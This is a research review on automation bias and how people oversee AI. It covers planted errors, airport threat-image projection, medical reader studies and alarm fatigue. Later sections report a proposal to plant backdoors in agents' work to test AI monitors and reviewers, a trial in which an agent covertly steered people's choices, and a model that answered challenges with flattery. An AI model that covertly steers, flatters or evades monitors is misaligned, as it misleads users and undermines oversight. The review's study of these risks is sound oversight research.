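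They also estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately, at 22% on average compared with the true 17%. Students who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, yet on average they followed less of its wrong advice. So an accurate sense of the AI's overall error rate did little to keep people from following its wrong advice on a particular sample.

A third experiment added a group that received the warning but no AI. The warning again partly protected people from the AI's wrong labels, but those who had the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it, even though people could do the task well alone.

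These results may differ from those of Kıyak and colleagues because checking took less effort in the tissue task. The evidence was on the screen next to the label, so a participant who felt doubtful only had to look again. A medical student who doubts a diagnosis has to work through the case, and a general warning doesn't show where to begin. The standard ChatGPT notice is also so familiar that people may learn nothing new from it.

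None of these studies compared a warning with a visible failure in a single experiment. The control-room studies come closest, because everyone in them received a warning and only some had also seen the aid fail. Seeing a failure clearly made a difference, but these studies can't show whether the warning did, because every group received one. Their results are also consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, since a few people who had seen the aid fail still followed wrong advice or missed a fault.

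### The missing experiments with language models

Few experiments show people an early mistake by a language model and then record whether they check its later answers. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people handle AI errors while pursuing a goal. They classify six as examining verification and only two as examining scepticism. They don't describe any of the 18 as varying whether participants had seen the AI fail earlier.

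Experiments by Anthis et al. and Dhuliawala et al. varied the mistakes people saw but measured their bids and bets, not how much they checked. Villavicencio et al. recorded checking but did not vary earlier mistakes.

A direct test would give everyone the same assistant and the same later work. First, one group would see the assistant miscount the letters in a word, another would see it make a mistake in the kind of work they would do later, and a third would see no mistake. Researchers would then record which sources each person opened, how long they spent on them, and how many wrong and right answers they rejected. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording behaviour, such as whether people consult sources or revise answers, because satisfaction and confidence are poor substitutes for it.

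Such a test would have to be much larger than the control-room studies. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of people who accept a single wrong answer. Manzey and colleagues had 44 in each group, and Bahner and colleagues had about a dozen.

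## Errors planted on purpose

People who oversee an AI system that rarely fails see few failures to learn from. Their employer can give them more by inserting known mistakes into the work and recording who catches them. By 1964 people had suggested mixing artificial signals with the real ones that radar operators and factory inspectors watch for, and airports now do this with fake bombs.

### Why people miss rare things

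The main reason to plant errors is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

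People can get much worse at spotting things as those things become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI that makes one mistake in a thousand outputs has an error rate of 0.1%, which would fall in the lower range, though reading text may differ from searching pictures.

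People could miss rare targets because they want more evidence before saying yes, or because they stop looking sooner. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response threshold was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the estimate of its size is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects and the team could analyse fewer than half of the eligible results.

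The evidence for stopping sooner is less consistent. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes shorter searches as a typical part of the effect, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the explanation in dynamic search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention instead. People probably do stop sooner as well as apply a stricter threshold, but the evidence for the stricter threshold is much stronger.

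It makes sense to be somewhat stricter about reporting a target when targets are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the standard rule for the best threshold is to require 99 times as much evidence when 1% of bags contain a target as when half do. The problem is that people also become stricter when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is with a bomb.

Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A company that tells its reviewers each time they correctly approve an AI output may therefore teach them to approve.

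### False bombs at the airport

Threat-image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent when the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing it. Such systems now add false threats to between 1% and 4% of bags.

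A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item is false. If so, the item disappears and the screener examines the bag again. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The system also reveals any false threat the screener missed. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

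These scores take a long time to become reliable. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. With about 100 false threats per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The airport added false threats to 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to examine about 3,450 bags to see 100. Experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. By the usual formula, that would take about 170 false threats per screener.

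Screeners with better scores on false threats were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle through the same airport in nearly 1,200 covert tests. An earlier study had found such a link in one set of data but not in another. The covert tests show that false threats can measure skill, but not that they improve it, because all of the screeners saw them. To show an improvement, researchers would have to compare screeners who see false threats with similar screeners who don't.

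Screeners may also recognise a false threat because it looks wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the items projected onto loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

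This seems to distort the scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), another 83 screeners searched the same images. They found items at odd angles more easily, but without that flaw the airport's overall miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Items that seemed to pass through others were no easier to find. The calculation covers only flaws that screeners can describe, and it doesn't show how often they would miss a carefully hidden real bomb.

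### People find what the planter planted

Laboratory experiments can test whether planted targets improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on them. The researchers added 50 displays that gave feedback, either scattered among the others or in one block. After each planted T, a red circle showed where it was. Adding these displays helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary ones.

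In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all of the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. When one in five planted targets was an O, they found slightly more of the Os. Detection of a letter improved more when it made up a larger share of the planted targets.

Becker and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 32 more students. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the displays included planted targets, but students inspected no more letters than before. They looked first at letters that resembled the target planted more often.

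This is a serious limit for AI oversight. Planted spelling mistakes would probably make reviewers look for spelling mistakes, and a chatbot's own silly errors would probably have the same effect. An employer that worries about invented legal citations has to plant invented legal citations, and nobody can plant a kind of error that hasn't been thought of yet.

Planting errors may also lead people to raise more false alarms. Jeremy Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase and concluded that planting had improved sensitivity. But their students raised false alarms on only about 1% of displays. If the whole improvement in the eye-tracking experiment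 had come from a lower threshold for reporting a target, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to just 1.8%, which a small study could easily miss. The eye movements are better evidence that sensitivity improved.

Suppose planted errors make a reviewer of AI output warier, so that they reject 80% of wrong outputs instead of 60%, but also 24% of correct ones instead of 10%. If 10 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, the reviewer stops two more errors and rejects about 1,400 more correct outputs. That is reasonable if a rejected output only gets a quick second look, as often happens at airport security, but not if someone has to redo the work.

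Other remedies may work as well as planting errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### Changing the feedback on a medical platform

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of planting, in which the extra targets were genuine. They ran the field experiment with DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants had to spot blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell. They got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. The rest were unlabelled, like those a customer would pay to have labelled.

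Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers made blasts 20% of the feedback images for some participants and 50% for others, so the 50% group saw blasts in about 30% of all images. Some participants in each group answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

With 20% blasts in the feedback, participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates became much more similar. A lower threshold for calling a cell a blast would produce the same change, so the result doesn't show that participants got better at telling blasts from other cells. The change is probably still worthwhile when a missed blast could be a missed cancer.

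The feedback images also determined the prizes. Saying "no" too readily loses more points when half of the scored images are blasts. So participants may have changed their answers because blasts seemed more common, because missing them lost more points, or both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the feedback without the prizes.

The experiment also suggests correcting people's estimates as an alternative to changing the feedback. Epping and colleagues combined nine people's probability estimates for each image and used the images with known answers to correct for people's shared tendency to guess too low. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the corrected estimates missed about 9% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Combining nine uncorrected yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts.

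Adding reviewers may not help when they all have the same bias. In older data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew that 10% of the cells were blasts, and the average student missed 51% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. When most people are likely to miss something, a majority vote makes a miss even more likely. Letting any one reviewer stop an output would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

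### Paying people to catch planted errors

Planting errors can also give reviewers a financial reason to check, without the steeply rising cost of paying for each correct output. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer force the AI to make a mistake on a random fraction ρ of tasks and pay a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects one.

Under the same simple assumptions as before (an effort e corrects an error with probability e and costs the reviewer e²/2), the expected gain per task is

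ρ × b × e − e²/2.

A risk-neutral reviewer stops adding effort when the extra expected pay no longer makes it worthwhile. This happens at e = ρ × b, where e is effort, ρ is the share of tasks with planted errors, and b is the payment for each correction. If 5% of tasks have planted errors and each correction pays 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The AI's own error rate isn't in the formula, so effort stays at 0.5 however accurate the AI becomes.

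The next table compares this with paying for correct outputs, using the same cost of effort:

| AI's own error rate | Average pay per task for effort 0.5, paying for correct outputs | Average pay per task for effort 0.5, paying for planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

The last column leaves out the cost of making the planted errors and the time spent reviewing them. Reviewers who dislike risk would also need larger bonuses. For example, a reviewer who values a bonus at its square root would need 100 per correction to put in the same effort, and the average pay would be 2.50.

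Yin and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind sustain effort if reviewers know the rules, maximise their own gain, and choose their effort before they know which tasks contain planted errors. They have not shown that real people respond this way, because their experiments used existing survey and protein data with simulated workers whose effort followed the theory. In these simulations, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70–80%, but human reviewers might get bored, guess which tasks were tests or ignore a small chance of a bonus. The contests on DiagnosUs and some airports' rewards for catching false threats are similar, but the studies of them did not compare people with and without the money.

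The model also leaves out an easy way to cheat, because it assumes that reviewers either accept the AI's answer or correct a real error. On a yes-or-no task, a reviewer could reverse every answer and collect every bonus, worth 0.5 per task, with no effort. Honest checking leaves the reviewer with only 0.125 after the cost of effort. To prevent this cheating, the employer would also have to check some ordinary outputs and withhold pay from reviewers who had made correct answers wrong.

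Reviewers must not be able to spot a planted error without doing the checking. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's outputs or reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers, but may not resemble the AI's natural errors. Past mistakes do resemble them, but include only those that somebody caught. Reviewers could therefore become very good at catching planted errors and still miss the errors that have always escaped notice, which matter most.

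### Testing the reviewers at AI companies

In November 2026 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed using planted flaws to test oversight inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. These companies increasingly let AI agents do their research, and other AI systems monitor the agents. People see very little of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50.

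The report recommends that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It cites airport screening and medical laboratories as precedents. US rules require the laboratories to test samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside patients' samples. Apollo has already tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

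The proposed measure, the share of planted flaws that gets past both monitors and reviewers, would reveal little about the reviewers. Suppose the monitors miss 10% of the planted flaws, and reviewers see fewer than one in 10,000 of the transcripts the monitors missed. About 10% of the flaws would then get past everyone, whether the reviewers catch every flaw they see or none. A company that wants to know how well its reviewers work also needs to show them planted flaws directly and report that result separately.

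Such a test would be slow at this scale. If 5% of the 50 transcripts reviewed each week contained planted flaws, reviewers would see about 130 in a year. A measured miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal whether reviewers miss most flaws, but not to detect a gradual decline in how many they catch. A company could plant more flaws, but reviewers would then spend more of their limited time on them instead of on real problems.

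Pistillo and colleagues also propose a more direct test for major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Companies would occasionally give the people in charge a deliberately flawed proposal from an AI agent and record how often they reject it. The report cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The test would also need sound proposals, because otherwise a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The Greek teachers' experiment had the same problem, since every suggested grade was wrong.

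As the report acknowledges, both tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A company could use a bad result as a warning, but a good result wouldn't prove that its reviewers would catch a real backdoor.

### Lost trust and escaped errors

Planted errors can make an AI look much worse than it is. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs and the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs, reviewers get about 51 mistakes per 1,000. Reviewers who don't know some errors were planted would conclude that the AI is right about 95% of the time instead of 99.9%, and might start rejecting good work. The debugging exercise by He and colleagues carried the same risk, since it showed people far more errors than the AI normally made.

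Employers can reduce this problem by pointing out each planted error after the reviewer has responded, as airports do. Doing so doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of planting errors. The students in Becker's study saw a red circle after every planted target and still found more of the ordinary targets.

Planting errors is much harder to justify with a chatbot's ordinary users than with paid reviewers, since many users would act on a wrong answer without checking it. An employer can tell paid reviewers about the planted errors in advance and hold back each output until they have reviewed it.

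Holding outputs back matters because reviewers can miss a planted error and release it with the output. A fake bomb on an X-ray screen is harmless if missed, but a backdoor planted in code works until someone removes it. Suppose reviewers check 20,000 outputs, 1,000 of which contain a planted error, and catch half of all errors. They miss 500 planted errors, which would be released if the outputs weren't held back. If the AI makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 outputs, the other 19,000 contain 19 mistakes, and the reviewers catch nine or ten of them.

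If the employer then fails to remove 1% of the planted errors that reviewers missed, five get through, which cancels about half of the benefit. At 2%, ten get through and the benefit is gone. Both figures assume that planted and natural errors do equal harm and that nobody would have checked the work otherwise. If the AI were wrong only once in 100,000 outputs, the failure rate that cancels the whole benefit would be a hundred times lower, because there would be fewer natural errors to catch and just as many planted ones to remove. An employer can avoid this danger by planting errors only in copies that it will never use, as long as reviewers can't tell the copies from the real work.

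## Evidence from workplaces and surveys

Most people who check AI at work see only the mistakes it happens to make, not planted errors. They check it over months, alongside other duties, and often nobody tells them what they missed. Medicine has some of the best records of what happens under these conditions, because hospitals log what doctors find and which warnings they dismiss.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

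In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

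Simple loss of skill does not explain this very well, although the paper's title calls it a risk of "deskilling". The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their later examinations without AI, so their abilities should not have faded in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. That would be a loss of vigilance, and vigilance might return faster than a lost skill.

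The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether busier doctors had hurried.

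Doctors also found adenomas in fewer examinations with the AI on, 25.3% compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, similar systems raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain both lower rates. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

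The fall was also very uneven. The later rates in this table are calculated from the paper's totals for each clinic:

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI arrived, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. Without Clinic 3, the overall fall is 4.5 points and no longer significant (p ≈ 0.09), although leaving out the clinic with the largest fall is bound to shrink the effect. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

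A larger Norwegian study found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for the mix of patients.

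The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The confidence interval for experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five points. The Norwegian doctors were also tested after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues think any harm may fade once people stop using the system. They also did not count polyps under 5 mm, so they would have missed a decline in finding those.

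A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, and reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. It also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Over three years, the doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could have masked a small loss of skill.

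Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the design of the Polish study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or patients. They find a similar pattern in aviation. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. US rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but this rule only protects against skills fading from disuse. The Polish doctors had plenty of practice without AI, and if they had become less attentive, more of it might not have helped.

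None of these studies tested whether visible errors protect people. Polyp detectors make visible errors when they mark things that aren't polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors can find these false markings exhausting. Comparing doctors who saw many false markings with doctors who saw few would show whether the markings kept them alert.

### Wrong advice to nurses and radiologists

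When the AI is on, the main danger is that people accept its mistakes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Some cases came with an AI prediction of whether the patient would soon need emergency care, some with notes highlighting relevant data, some with both and some with neither.

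The researchers scored people on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they report that participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. A score can fall by more than 100% because people can rate emergencies lower than other cases. For example, a nurse who rates emergencies four points higher than other cases when working alone would rate them 0.8 points lower if she did 120% worse.

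The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone. These easy-task errors should have been the simplest to catch, and the vital signs and laboratory results were on the screen. Yet participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and adding notes that contradicted the predictions made little difference. Seeing a prediction seems to have changed how participants read the data.

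Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
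|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists saw AI suggestions throughout, so the table doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to hospitals. The ten correct suggestions at the start had also given the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

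Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British readers of screening mammograms judge 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, judge the same cases again with a commercial AI system. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. On 14 cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, however, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

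AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' suggestion that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false positives. The results don't establish that readers recognize false alarms, or that false alarms are harmless. Readers became less likely to report a cancer in both sets of cases, which would also happen if the AI had made them demand more evidence before reporting anything. Low scores may also have reassured them. In one example, the AI marked three areas of a normal mammogram but gave none a score above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there without AI, and only two did so with it. Practice may also have played a part, because everyone did the unaided round first.

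Eye tracking showed that readers looked at fewer points per second in the cancers the AI had missed. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the drop in detection to this. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 points per second, about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing, much like the students in the control-room simulation who opened the right readings and did not register them.

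Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* provides some indirect support for this. In that study, readers of X-rays gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram studies, but the tasks and measures also differed.

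Even people who reach the right judgement may not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes saw a wrong AI estimate of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI. The Greek teachers who had an answer key and left a wrong grade partly uncorrected may have done something similar.

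Radiologists can also give good advice too little weight. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his colleagues gave an AI tool to more than 225 radiologists and found no average gain in accuracy, even though the tool alone did better than about three quarters of them. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring explains that the radiologists moved towards the AI's assessment, but not far enough when it was confident. When it was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate than they were without it. Moehring thinks they treated the assessment as a second, independent opinion, although it came from the same X-ray they had looked at.

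So the same group of professionals can both overrely and underrely on AI. Someone who always moves part of the way towards the AI's answer loses some of the benefit when it is right and takes on some of the error when it is wrong. A general warning to trust AI less would fix only the overreliance and make the underreliance worse.

These were all short reader studies, and most used far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see. They show how professionals respond to a wrong suggestion, but not whether they would learn from a year of such suggestions. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a brief note whenever they and the AI disagree. After a year, the department would have a record of where its system fails, as long as someone also checked who was right in each case.

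### False alarms as small visible errors

Hospital staff have dealt with false alarms for much longer. A warning about a harmless drug combination is a small error that a doctor can often recognise at once, and some staff see dozens of these warnings a day. Many come from simple rules rather than modern AI, but they show what happens when a system constantly makes small mistakes.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. It also describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and brought it back with 75% fewer alerts.

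A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors have stopped paying attention. If 92% of the 48 alerts in an admission are trivial, about four matter, and a perfect doctor would override the other 44. A doctor who overrides 87% of alerts at random has nearly the same override rate, but heeds only one important alert in every two admissions. The rate alone therefore can't show whether doctors are picking out the important alerts or have stopped paying attention.

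Better evidence comes from a separate study, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which tracked a single type of alert for five years. It covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slower to break down some common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before. For the other patients, the override rate works out to only 4%. Doctors overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the more serious genetic variant and 39% for those with the milder one.

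These doctors seem to have been using what they knew about the patient. Someone who has already taken a painkiller without trouble is probably at less risk, though the data don't show whether the overrides were safe. The override rate was 40% in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, with no significant difference between years. If repeated alerts had steadily worn doctors down, the rate should have risen.

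How a system presents an alert matters too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often a three-level system at one specialist hospital stopped a questionable prescription:

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The overall figure of 33% hides these differences. The levels may also differ in how easily a doctor can proceed despite an alert, so the table doesn't prove that doctors judged each alert on its merits. But a reminder that changes one prescription in a hundred is close to useless, and it may lead people to click past the next alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit in this way, causing doctors to miss alerts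 that could prevent harm.

Most of the evidence from intensive care is about how nurses feel. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites research in which alarm fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%. In a survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. Neither figure shows whether the alarms nurses ignored were the false ones.

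False alarms affect people's behavior, but how often people ignore an alarm also depends on the patient and on how the system presents the alarm. To isolate the effect of the error rate, researchers need alarms they already know to be true or false. *Cry Wolf* (Roden, 2020) provides such a test for computer security, with 73 true and false alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to travel between in time. By varying the share of false alerts, researchers can see whether analysts get worse at telling real attacks from false alarms or just dismiss more of both.

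### Invented citations and other publicised mistakes

Some AI mistakes become famous, so people can learn from errors they never saw. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. Courts in several countries have since sanctioned lawyers for the same thing.

People who know that AI makes up quotes can still publish them. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that a book about how AI reshapes reality contained several invented or misattributed quotes. Earlier that year, a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotes that an AI had made up. Both writers must have known that language models invent things. But an invented quote looks like a real one, so knowing the risk helps only if the writer looks up each quote.

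The number of such cases can grow even as individual lawyers learn to be more careful. Suppose 10,000 lawyers use AI and 1% of them file an invented citation in a year, which makes 100 cases. If the number of users grows to 100,000 and the rate falls to 0.3%, there will be 300 cases. The count may also rise because courts and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting invented citations. To study individual learning, researchers would have to follow the same lawyers and see how often those who had been caught, or had read about someone who was, checked their next filing.

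Broader counts also can't show whether individual users became more careful. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of overreliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, while their share of all incidents stayed roughly steady. This could have happened if people learned nothing, or if each user became more careful while the number of users grew.

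Workplaces can also give people little reason to check. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that the main reason they neglected to check AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. This is roughly what Dell'Acqua's model predicts for people who have to do the checking but don't bear the consequences of a mistake. A colleague's public embarrassment might give workers more reason to check for a while, if it makes managers start looking for errors.

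Asking a chatbot to check its own answer is easy but works poorly. In a Harvard study described by Axios, consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they thought were wrong. Instead of correcting the answer, the model often tried harder to persuade them, sometimes with flattery. A worker who has noticed a mistake can therefore be persuaded to accept it, and a survey asking whether people check AI output would not detect this.

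Surveys also depend on people judging their own work accurately. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. If developers can be wrong about whether a tool saved them time, they can also be wrong about how carefully they reviewed its code. To find out, an employer would have to look at which changes they opened, tested and reversed.

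## Overseeing AI that rarely makes visible mistakes

Workplace records mostly contain mistakes that somebody noticed, and developers rely heavily on the same mistakes to improve their systems. They fix the visible errors that users report, but errors that look like correct work stay in the product. After several rounds of this, the system makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them go unnoticed.

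### How silent errors come to dominate

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and users can notice 60 of the errors without special effort. A year later, the system makes half as many errors, but users can notice only 10% of them:

| Per 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 | 50 |
| Visible errors | 60 | 5 |
| Silent errors | 40 | 45 |
| Silent errors for each visible one | 0.7 | 9 |

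The error rate has halved, but users see only a twelfth as many errors. Someone who still assumed that 60% of errors are visible would see five and infer a total of about eight, when there are 50.

Users who reject only the answers that look wrong get more usable answers after the improvement, but the answers they accept are no more reliable. They accepted 940 answers before the improvement, 4.3% of which were wrong, and now accept 995, 4.5% of which are wrong.

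If the developer had fixed only visible errors, 40 silent ones would remain. The other five could come from bad fixes, which replace an obviously broken answer with a plausible wrong one, or from users giving the system harder work. Real systems may do better, because developers also run tests with known answers, and better training can remove both visible and silent errors.

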